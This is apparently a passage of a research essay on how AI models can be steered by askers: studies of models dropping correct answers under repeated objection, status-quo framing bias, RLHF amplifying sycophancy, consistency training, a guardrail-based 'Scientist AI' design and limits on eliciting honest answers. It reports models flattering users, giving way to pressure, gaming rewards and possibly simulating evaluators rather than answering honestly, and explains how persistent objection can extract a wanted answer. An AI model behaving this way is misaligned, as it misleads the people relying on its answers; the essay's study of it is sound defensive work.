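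Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, so "every model gave way" means that each model gave up some of its right answers but kept most of them. Roughly eight in ten of the answers *that changed* did so at the first disagreement. If the researchers challenged 1,000 correct answers and 330 changed, about 265 would have changed at once, so a single objection would have overturned about one correct answer in four. UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, told UN News that models can reverse their answer in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, which sounds like a much higher rate.

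The made-up evidence came last, so it was tried only on answers that two earlier challenges had not changed. The figure therefore also doesn't mean that disagreement persuades models more than evidence does.

A fair test also needs a control in which nobody objects to the answer, like the one Huang and Zhang used. They note that several well-known studies of such challenges had no control of this kind, so some of the changes that researchers attribute to pressure may be due to chance.

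*SPINE* (2026) measured every five turns how often models had abandoned a correct position under pressure, and the rate rose for all of them. The measure is cumulative, so it could not have fallen, and it includes some cases where the model was wrong from the start. Still, the rise suggests that an asker who keeps objecting will often get a model to give way when two objections would not have been enough.

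University of Arizona researchers held long conversations with seven models, some of which alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement (University of Arizona News, *Study*, 2026). An asker can exploit this by stopping when the model agrees with her. If each objection has a 10% chance of getting the answer she wants, ten objections give her a 65% chance of getting it at least once. This is like trying ten wordings and keeping the best result, except that she picks from the answers in one conversation rather than from the answers to different prompts.

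The seven models in the Arizona study are all several generations old. Three came from OpenAI, and the other four were DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3-70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements that the user kept repeating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret, so that ranking means little. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics, which is the finding most likely to hold for newer models.

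Studies disagree about whether objecting also fixes mistakes. Four of the Arizona models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. But *Not One Belief* (2026) found that an objection with no content makes models abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones, and that asking again doesn't correct them either. This may be because a second attempt helps a model that has learned the answer but slipped, but not one that never learned it. *Not One Belief* also found that, for short factual answers, almost all the persuasive effect comes from the suggested answer itself. A clerk who wants a particular figure will therefore probably have more success naming it than asking "Are you sure?"

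### When the oracle ought to give way

An oracle that never changed its answer would be useless to anyone who had spotted a real mistake. How much an objection should change the answer depends on whether the person objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

Take an oracle that is right 90% of the time, and an engineer who objects to 80% of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. After she objects, the chance that the oracle was right is

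(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%

so it should think again. The clerk, by contrast, objects to any answer that is bad for the footbridge, whether right or wrong. Her objection is no evidence about the answer, and the chance stays at 90%. The oracle usually can't tell which of them it is dealing with, so it may reasonably become a little less sure when anyone objects.

Steering is easier to see when the asker repeats an objection. If the engineer says "that's wrong" five times, the last four add almost no information to the first. If the oracle holds firm at the first objection and gives in at the fifth without hearing a new argument, the engineer's persistence has steered it. A new argument is different, because the oracle can check whether it works.

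Made-up evidence is harder to deal with because the oracle may be unable to check it. On an obscure subject, one untraceable study might reasonably change an estimate a little, which may partly explain why the Arizona models did worse there. On carbon dioxide, the existing evidence is so strong that one unknown study should hardly matter.

Like Seo and colleagues, some testers count good and bad changes separately. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, SycEval, that did this and in which leading models gave way 58% of the time, including changes towards the right answer. SycoBench-600, a newer test described in *FIGS* (2026), also scores how selectively a model accepts corrections. *FIGS* adds that a model can acknowledge a user's worry without endorsing what the user says. If the clerk complains that the town has waited ten years for a footbridge, the model can reply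 "I can see why that's frustrating" without conceding anything, as long as it keeps its estimate at 40%.

### Calling a plan old or new

The clerk's remaining method is to describe her plan as something the town already does, without changing the wording of her opinion or the number of attempts.

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with policy dilemmas. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would cut their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

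ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a test of six chatbots on 24 scenarios, which combined four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. Each scenario ran with every whole-number cost from 1 to 100%, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 replies in total. A separate AI model sorted the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. The chatbots favoured going ahead with about 70% of existing plans and about 34% of new ones. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

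Many of the 28,800 prompts differ from the next by a single percentage point, so the variety comes from the 24 scenarios. The study also reports that the odds of a go-ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The odds are 70 to 30 for existing plans and 34 to 66 for new ones, a ratio of about 4.5, so the higher figure presumably comes from a statistical model that compares similar cases. Because these are ratios of odds, a chatbot was only about twice as likely to say yes to an existing plan, not 7.5 times as likely.

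A lean towards "no" might explain some of the gap. In the turbine example, a chatbot that simply preferred saying no would have rejected both introducing the pause and repealing it. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, models in an earlier study favoured inaction more than people did and also leaned towards "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. But according to the university's own account, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots said "yes" to 70% of existing plans when asked whether to proceed. A lean towards "no" can't explain that, so at least part of the effect is probably a real preference for what already exists.

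People also prefer the status quo. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a large national sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Those told the layout was planned rated it lower than those told it already existed, and this description affected ratings more than whether people cycled or regularly drove.

Some of the preference for existing policies is sensible, because they have survived some scrutiny, people have adapted to them, and scrapping them has costs. A good oracle should take account of those facts, and an asker who lies about them is supplying false evidence. But an asker can often choose between two true descriptions. If a trial bus lane is due to end in March, she can ask either whether to keep the bus lane or whether to introduce a permanent one. The lane, the traffic and the costs are the same in both cases, so if the recommendation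 changed with the wording, she would have steered it. The council can guard against this by asking both questions or, as Wynes suggests, by asking the chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

The same researchers found no strong sign of the bias in two everyday subjects. When people asked for recipes, 40% of the suggestions were vegetarian or vegan, and when they asked about home heating, 21% were heat pumps. These tests are weaker than the policy dilemmas, which were controlled so that only the framing varied. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric. The researchers call that result tentative, and a user's old car is also fair evidence of what she likes.

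### Where pushing fails

Models don't give in to the asker on every subject. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, researchers put eleven vaccine myths to models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes in the voice of a convinced believer. Every model rejected every myth, and medical experts rated the replies as accurate, though the replies to believers were harder to read. This conflicts less with the climate results than it seems to, because the myths are famous and have well-known rebuttals, and because the experiment varied how the user put the question, whereas the UNESCO researchers kept disputing the answer.

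Newer models also differ a great deal. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave up correct positions least often among the commercial models in *SPINE*, and Claude Opus 5 held firm in Huang and Zhang's moral disputes. In *SPINE*, models that resisted better were also more likely to return to the right position after a partial concession, so an asker who wants to keep the concession has to stop before the model reverses it. *SPINE* suggests that firmness depends partly on what developers train for. Training against harmful output penalises endorsing a stereotype, so models learn to refuse when pressed to endorse one, but no comparable training teaches them to keep to a plain fact when someone persistently denies it.

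*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) looked inside models as users expressed scepticism about science. Some models registered the scepticism and resisted it. Others gave steady answers only by accident, and their steadiness didn't carry over to later turns or other subjects. In the most safety-critical case examined, it reversed. To find out whether a model will resist a determined clerk, a tester therefore has to try it on her subject, over a conversation as long as she is likely to hold.

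## Training an oracle not to take up the asker's aims

Developers may tune an oracle on the preferences of thousands of raters before a council asks it anything. If those raters prefer agreeable answers, the oracle can learn to give agreeable answers to the council too.

### From raters' tastes to a model's habits

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. Developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices by giving every answer a score. In the usual version, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If they choose an agreeable answer over a correction 60% of the time, the agreeable answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher.

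Next, the developers train the model to earn high scores without letting it drift too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, its chance of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* becomes

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

where *r* is the score and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief that the untuned model endorses 30% of the time. To keep the sums simple, give all the agreeable answers one score and all the corrections another, 0.41 lower. With β at 1, the model endorses the belief 39% of the time. With β at 4, it does so 68% of the time, although the raters' preference was only 60 to 40. A model that was nearly sure of the facts, and endorsed the belief only 1% of the time, would rise to just 5% under the stronger push.

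The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose raters favour the agreeable answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average log-odds then favour the correction, so gentle training makes the model agree less.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor sycophantic answers, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that didn't, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that went along with the user scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model became more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. Reward models therefore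 don't always score sycophantic answers higher, which may be why Yang and colleagues found that preference tuning often didn't raise sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share any misconception in it. They did not test this. If they are right, a thumbs-up button in a chat window is a particularly bad source of ratings, since the person pressing it is judging the answer to her own question.

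Researchers have proposed subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop tuning from raising agreement above its original level, and they prove that no other fix with this effect would change the tuned model less. They didn't test the method, though they cite earlier experiments in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy. It needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when an answer agrees through its choice of facts. At best, it returns the model to the level of deference it had before tuning.

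### What later training adds

That level is above zero because base models already defer to claims in the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that later training hardly changes which claims are more persuasive. They compared ten pairs of claims, such as a user's insistence and a professor's, across all their models and question sets. In 196 of 200 cases, the claim that swayed the base model more also swayed the finished model more.

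Just adding "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B, so much of that effect doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Better raters wouldn't remove this part, because it doesn't come from a wish to please anybody.

Later training also made the lead of a model's preferred answer over the runner-up two to twenty times as large. A suggestion changes the answer only if it shifts the model's preference by more than this lead, so the finished models changed their answers less often, even though suggestions generally shifted their preferences at least as much as before. A developer who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that the training had made the model less deferential.

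In conversation the finished models did much worse. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52% of their right answers to B when it came before the question, but 61 to 100% when the user said it after the model had answered. Human ratings can't be the only cause. When a user merely objected, the Tülu-3 model changed its answer most often after its first stage of tuning, which uses example responses and no ratings. The preference stage reduced the problem in Tülu-3, but in OLMo-2 the problem grew at every stage. The finished Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept about three quarters of its firmest answers when the user named an alternative, so a developer can train a model to converse without making it change its answer every time. The study can't identify which part of the training made the difference.

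### Rewarding the same answer with and without the cue

*Consistency training* trains a model to give the same answer to two frames with the same evidence. The developer asks the model a plain question and records its answer. She then adds a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and trains the model to give the answer it gave before. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the model's own reply to the plain question is the target.

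*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of consistency training on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One, which James Chua and colleagues introduced, trains the model to produce the same words as it does for the plain question. The other trains its internal activations to match those it has when it reads the plain question. Both reduced sycophancy about equally well, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, avoided the user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after the activation version. That leaves a lot of sycophancy, though larger models may do better.

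A second comparison found narrower benefits. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four versions of the method, always placing the cue before the question. All four versions weakened that cue's effect but did less against other kinds of cue, such as a planted earlier answer. When the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the two versions that train a model's internal workings removed less than a tenth of its effect. This gap matters because models follow claims at the end of a prompt more readily than claims at the start.

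The study also shows how a test can overstate a model's independence. After one kind of training, the Gemma model answered D to 54% of plain questions. A model that always answered D would resist every suggestion except D, so it would appear independent even though its answers were useless.

Gupta and colleagues found that correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which they count as a weakness. It may be an advantage for an asker who wants a second opinion. But it would be a serious fault if the model also learned to ignore the inspector's report of cracks in the bridge. The experiments didn't test for this, though they cite other work in which suppressing sycophancy made models worse at changing their answers for good reasons.

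Consistency training can even increase sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To create sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems where the user had the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models went on to confirm wrong answers too. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42% of the consistency training runs reduced this fault, and more runs worsened it than reduced it. The same methods usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task.

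Africa and Mani's explanation is that training a model to agree with itself strengthens whatever it already does consistently. Five of their seven methods don't compare a question with and without a cue. One, for example, keeps whichever answer the model is most confident in. But the two methods that Irpan and colleagues tested were also among the seven, so a developer can't assume that those two will help and needs to measure sycophancy before and after training, with cues the training didn't use.

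### Keeping claims apart from facts

The crude oracle built from a century of council minutes learned what councils say about bridges, but residents used it to find out about the bridges themselves. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI design is meant to prevent this confusion by changing the training data.

The designers mark every record as either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is a communication act, written in the form "source S claimed X" with the date and place of publication. For example, an old minute describing the bridge as dangerous becomes "In March 1974 the council's minutes stated that the bridge was dangerous", which is true even if the bridge was sound.

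"The bridge was dangerous" is then a separate statement whose truth nobody has observed. The predictor has to give it a probability, and training makes the predictor consider it as one possible explanation of the minute. A companion model, the *explainer*, proposes other explanations, such as that the council was hoping for a grant to build a new bridge, and the predictor judges how probable each one is. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain most of the data, because one weak girder can explain a minute, an inspection report and a lorry driver's complaint, whereas the council's hope for a grant would explain only the minute.

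The target of training is a *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that results from starting with a broad prior and taking account of all the data:

P(y | x, D) = P(y and x and D) / P(x and D)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context the asker supplies, *D* is the fixed set of training records, and the probabilities on the right come from the prior. Nobody can calculate this exactly for statements about the whole world, so the predictor learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest in a limited sense. Its answers can be wrong, but they depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of the model, not on what anyone would do with them.

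### No reward for consequences

Training must also never reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would bring about. This rules out tuning on users' approval. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best, because a version could do best by making its own forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence-invariance* and define it by shuffling possible futures. Let σ be any rearrangement of the possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves all the prior probabilities. Write σQ for the predictor *Q* after the same relabelling. If J(Q) measures how far *Q* is from its target, the rule requires

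J(σQ) = J(Q)

for every such σ, and the steps of training must treat *Q* and σQ alike too.

Suppose two firms, Ash and Birch, are equally likely to win the contract to repair the bridge, and the prior otherwise treats them alike. Swapping their names in every future is one such rearrangement. If a training rule gave a predictor better marks because its forecasts led the town to hire Ash, the marks would change after the swap, so the rule wouldn't meet the definition. A rule that only measures distance from the posterior gives the same marks before and after the swap.

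The definition guards better against steering towards some targets than others. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at each step, partly in response to announced forecasts. A predictor that is itself consequence-invariant can't pull the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull on one side of zero has a mirror image on the other. It could pull the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The rule applies only to training, so the trained predictor may still break the symmetry by accident.

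### The guardrail and the safety bound

The predictor never decides whether to release an answer. The scaffold around it does that, with a check called a *guardrail*. The designers name a harm, *H*, and the scaffold asks the predictor how likely *H* is if it releases the answer and how likely if it stays silent. It withholds the answer when

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit *p* means log(p / (1 − p)) and α is a threshold the designers choose. If explaining how to loosen the bridge's bolts would raise the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to 1%, the difference is about 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would keep the explanation back.

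A guardrail is only as good as the predictor behind it, and training might happen to produce one that underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set limit over its whole period of use. They prove that at any point in training

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training might start from are sorted into groups with about the same training error, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These values are invented, and according to the paper, neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

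Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because of that assumption. One false belief, such as that flattery never harms anybody, might cause thousands of the mistakes at once. They reply that such an error would tend to clash with the rest of the predictor's knowledge and so reduce its accuracy in training. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

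They prove that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, and that the bound holds if *C* has some finite value. They argue, without proof, that both factors are small, that training gets close to the posterior, and that statements of fact take on their literal meaning. The safety case also has to assume that a guarded predictor using the exact posterior would be safe over a long run of answers, because many small, acceptable risks can add up.

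The paper reports no experiments and gives no finished method for sorting text into claims and facts. It proposes tests, such as checking that paraphrases get the same probability and searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training errors. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

### What an asker could still change

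The design has a clear advantage in handling the wording of factual questions, because the probability of a statement depends only on the possible worlds in which it is true. "The bridge will stay open all winter" and "The bridge will not close at any time this winter" are true in the same worlds, so the exact posterior gives them the same probability. If the predictor's answers differ, either it has made an approximation error or the statements don't quite mean the same thing. But the predictor has to learn from data which sentences are equivalent, so it can make mistakes. The safety bound doesn't limit ordinary errors of this kind, because a forecast that leans a few points towards the outcome a council hopes for usually isn't part of any coordinated path to *H*.

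The input could present a stated opinion as a communication act, such as "the clerk wrote that the footbridge will finish on budget". The predictor can then treat the opinion as evidence from a source whose reliability it estimates. If the clerk says this about every project, her opinion should hardly change the forecast.

The predictor accepts only statements that are true or false. "Should the town close the bridge?" isn't one, so somebody has to replace it with a statement such as "If the bridge closes, at least ten shops on the east bank will shut within a year." The probabilities will be accurate whichever statements a resident chooses, but they will all favour keeping the bridge open if the resident asks only about shops, and closing it if the resident asks only about cracks.

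Whoever chooses the harm, *H*, has even more power. Suppose the predictor gives the bridge a 30% chance of failing this winter. If *H* is a death on the bridge, publishing the forecast makes *H* less likely, so the guardrail allows it. If *H* is the closure of the bridge, publishing the forecast might raise the chance of *H* from 5% to 40%, a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would suppress the warning. The predictor is equally honest in both cases. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harm to people and describe it as a difficult question that they don't resolve.

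People also choose α and write the rest of the scaffold, including the rule for picking one forecast when several would come true if announced. Heitzig's set-valued answers avoid the need to pick one. Bengio and colleagues require such rules to be explicit and open to audit, so an outsider could at least find the bias. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the predictor. The program that hid the kettle company's complaint form one click at a time would work just as well with this predictor, unless someone had listed hidden complaint forms as a harm.

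### The limits of rewarding true answers

A simpler plan would be to keep human evaluators but have them reward truth instead of agreeableness. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show why this can't guarantee an honest oracle, even if the evaluators never make a mistake during training. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the answer to which the system assigns the highest probability. The difficulty is that evaluators can't base rewards on facts they can't observe.

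In one example, an engineer trains a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and all her labels are right. The model would score perfectly in training by following either of two rules: "say whether the code is correct" or "say what the engineer would say". The rules give different answers only for code with faults too subtle for her to notice, and her training set contains no such code.

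The main theorem covers any evaluator who is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. A related theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If systems can learn to predict those mistakes, every fully capable one will simulate the evaluator, because that earns the most reward.

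The first theorem shows only that the bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Rewarding true answers is still much better than rewarding pleasant ones, but the evaluators are often the askers, or people much like them. A council that rewards an oracle for accurate forecasts of building costs, which it can check within a year or two, might get an honest oracle, or one that predicts what the council will accept as accurate. The two would differ on questions such as whether the footbridge will hurt the market's trade over 30 years, where the council can't check the answer and most needs honest advice.

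Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI, and one of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote the 2026 paper on that design. In theory, the design doesn't meet the theorem's main condition, which is that the training objective favors none of the predictors that do equally well. Only the posterior gets a perfect score under the design's objective, and the posterior depends on the prior and the records, not on anyone's judgment of the answers.

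The problem may return through the meaning the predictor gives to statements. It might treat "the bridge is dangerous" as meaning "a competent engineer would call the bridge dangerous", which fits most of the records just as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to settle on the literal meaning because it explains more of the data, but they accept that they have only partly solved the problem. The two meanings give different answers only about bridges that competent engineers would misjudge, and a town could hardly identify those bridges by asking its engineers.

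## An asking procedure that limits steering

Few askers can retrain an oracle, and changing the model can also do harm. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a tiny set of a model's internal numbers that supported sycophancy. The models became much less sycophantic, but they also made less use of corrections from reliable sources. An asker can leave the model alone and change what it reads instead, by following an elicitation protocol such as this one:

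1. State the decision that the answer will serve.
2. Write and record the question before seeing any reply.
3. Have someone without a stake, or a separate model, restate it neutrally.
4. Write matched versions that lean in opposite directions.
5. Write several neutral paraphrases, and plan to ask each one in fresh sessions.
6. Fix the answer format and the rule for combining replies, then send the queries.
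7. Report the spread of the replies and every wording used.

Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, on models or on human experts, but apparently no one has tested the whole sequence.

The protocol is too much work for most questions. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a quick way to choose the ones that justify the work. The analyst makes a rough estimate of each unknown, moves each in turn to the top and bottom of its likely range, and sees whether the result changes. If the council would close the old road bridge whether a repair cost £1 million or £3 million, a rough estimate of the cost is enough.

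### The decision and the record

The question "Should the town close the bridge?" leaves open what would count as a good enough reason. So the council first writes down what it will do with each possible answer. For example, it might close the bridge if the chance of a failure this winter is above 10%. The council can then see which facts matter. The main drawback is the time this takes, since councillors may disagree about the 10%. The usual mistake is to write down a preferred result as if it were the decision, as in "decide how to justify the closure". The council keeps its written plan in its files and out of any factual query, because the plan could influence the reply.

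It also helps to ask only for what nobody can look up. O'Hagan led five experts in estimating how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in Britain in 2035. Good figures existed for the current rate of illness and the future population, so he asked the experts only how much the rate would change.

Next, the clerk records the question before anyone sees a reply, because the council can't judge a reply without knowing how many others she discarded. This takes almost no effort if a program saves every query. But she could try out wordings on her own phone and record only the one whose reply she liked best, so somebody else should send the queries. If a reply shows that the question was badly written, she can change it, as long as the record includes both versions.

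She should write down her own estimate too. Some forensic laboratories similarly require an examiner to analyse the print from the crime scene, and record how confident she is, before she sees the suspect's print.

### A neutral restatement

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the best direct test of neutral restatement. The researchers began with 40 yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether it is better to end a failing relationship quickly. A model turned each question into ten statements. Each statement made the claim in the question or its opposite, either plainly or as something that "I" or "the user" believed or was convinced of. Together with the original questions, these made 440 prompts.

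GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded every reply from 0 to 3 on each of five faults: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, fitting the answer to the user's preferences, and seeking approval.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. If those are percentages of the 15-point scale, the gap is 3.6 points. Across all replies, the median score was 1 and the maximum was 11. "I believe" drew more sycophancy than a plain statement, and "I am convinced" drew slightly more than "I believe".

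Dubois and colleagues then tried three ways of treating the statements. In the untreated version, the model repeated the statement before answering it, so repetition couldn't explain the results. The estimates in the table are on a log-odds scale, where lower means less sycophantic. The last column converts them into the odds that a reply exceeds any given sycophancy score, with the untreated odds set to 1.

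| What happened to the statement | Estimate | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeated it and answered | 1.13 | 1 |
| The model repeated it and answered "without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| The model turned it into a question and answered in the same session | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| A separate model turned it into a question and passed on only the question | −0.55 | 0.19 |

The separate model probably did best because the answering model never saw the original statement. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) similarly reports that rewriting unclear test questions helped as a separate step but not when one model rewrote and answered them in a single pass. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" was much less effective, and worked less well than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

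*System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* already tested the idea of rewriting a prompt before answering it in 2023. At the time, an irrelevant remark about the Californian city of Sunnyvale could change models' answers about where a politician was born. Having a model first rewrite the prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant material made its answers more factual and less sycophantic.

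All 40 questions in the study by Dubois and colleagues were debatable, so nobody could check whether the less sycophantic replies were also more accurate. Two of the three tested models also graded the replies, and their grades differed by 1.44 on the log-odds scale, nearly as much as the effect of the best treatment. Both models graded every reply, so this difference doesn't invalidate the comparisons.

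A bigger problem is that a neutral question contains no opinion for a reply to agree with excessively. Some of the gap between questions and statements may therefore come from the grading, even where the advice was the same. The study also used single exchanges and models that are now old. Still, a separate rewrite takes only one extra query, and the UK AI Security Institute notes in its own summary of *Ask Don't Tell* that users can rephrase their prompts themselves, asking "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe it.

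### What a neutral rewrite can lose or keep by mistake

A model that rewrites a statement as a question can leave the asker's opinion in it. Dubois and colleagues published ten examples of their rewrites. Five of the original statements were negative, and three of those rewrites kept the negation, as in "Do probiotics not meaningfully reduce IBS symptoms for most people?" The negation shows what answer the asker expects. Their instructions also told the model to repeat anything that was already a question, so "Should the town close the dangerous old bridge?" would have kept the word "dangerous".

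*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives stricter instructions, which have a model remove stated opinions, flattery, signs of status and emotional language from a conversation. A fresh copy of the answering model then replies to the rewritten conversation. But the instructions also include the warning "Do not mechanically strip context." If the rewriter takes out the inspector's report of cracks because it sounds alarming, the oracle will answer without knowing about the cracks.

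Forensic scientists have argued about this for years. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their previous judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Examiners often receive potentially biasing information with the evidence. Over 40% of formal requests for a forensic examination mention the suspect's criminal record, according to Dror (2025) in *Biased and Biasing*.

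Defenders of context reply that more information makes decisions more accurate, and sometimes it does. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* notes that investigators often need it to decide the manner of a death, such as whether a gunshot wound was suicide or murder. But a confession has no bearing on how similar two fingerprints are. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept a weaker match. Even a small change of this kind can greatly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

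One solution is to give the two jobs to different people. In *Sequential Unmasking*, a case manager knows the whole story and decides what to test and how, while the analyst gets only what the analysis requires. For an oracle, the rewriter can be the case manager. He reads the whole file, including the petition and the angry letters, and passes on to the oracle only the facts that bear on the question.

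This gives the rewriter a lot of power. If he thinks last year's flood is irrelevant, he leaves it out of the question, and his own wording frames the question in a new way. A model doing the rewriting has biases too, such as the bias toward existing policies that chatbots showed in the Waterloo tests. Rewriting can also make a query worse. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that every method it tested for rewriting search queries lowered the best search model's performance, possibly because the extra words diluted what the user had wanted.

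The clerk should therefore check the rewrite for missing facts, but she should not be allowed to restore her adjectives. The record should list everything the rewriter deleted. If she and the rewriter disagree about whether a detail is relevant, they can ask the question both with and without it.

### Leaning both ways on purpose

To find out how easily the oracle would have changed its answer to the neutral question, the clerk adds "The council is very worried about the bridge" to one copy of the question and "The council is not at all worried about the bridge" to another. The difference between the replies directly measures steering on this question.

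This test takes two more sets of queries. It is unreliable if one slanted sentence pushes harder than the other or contains evidence, as "the engineers are worried" would. For the same reason, averaging the two replies doesn't give a neutral answer. Comparing them shows how sensitive the oracle is to slanted wording, but the answer should come from the neutral wordings.

The clerk also needs to know how much two replies would differ even if the wording stayed the same. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared models' analyses of legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries, and included control pairs as a baseline. All seven models treated the main pairs less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points on the paper's scale. For the bridge, the clerk can get a baseline by asking the question several times in the same words.

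Another approach is to have the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić showed models ten worked examples of this reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score under strongly worded opinions fell from 1.40 to almost zero, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to contradict users, did so even more. The worked examples came from the same collection of debate questions as the test, so the method might do less well on other subjects. Telling models not to be sycophantic helped some of them but made Llama 4 Scout worse, so an asker shouldn't rely on that instruction.

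AI companies use matched pairs to test whether their models are politically even-handed. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), models received 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was less politically biased than its own previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). That claim is compatible with Anthropic's results, which didn't include OpenAI's older models.

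An oracle ought to tell users on opposite sides the same thing, which even-handedness in this sense doesn't require. A model that wrote an equally glowing essay for each side would score high because it had served both users equally well.

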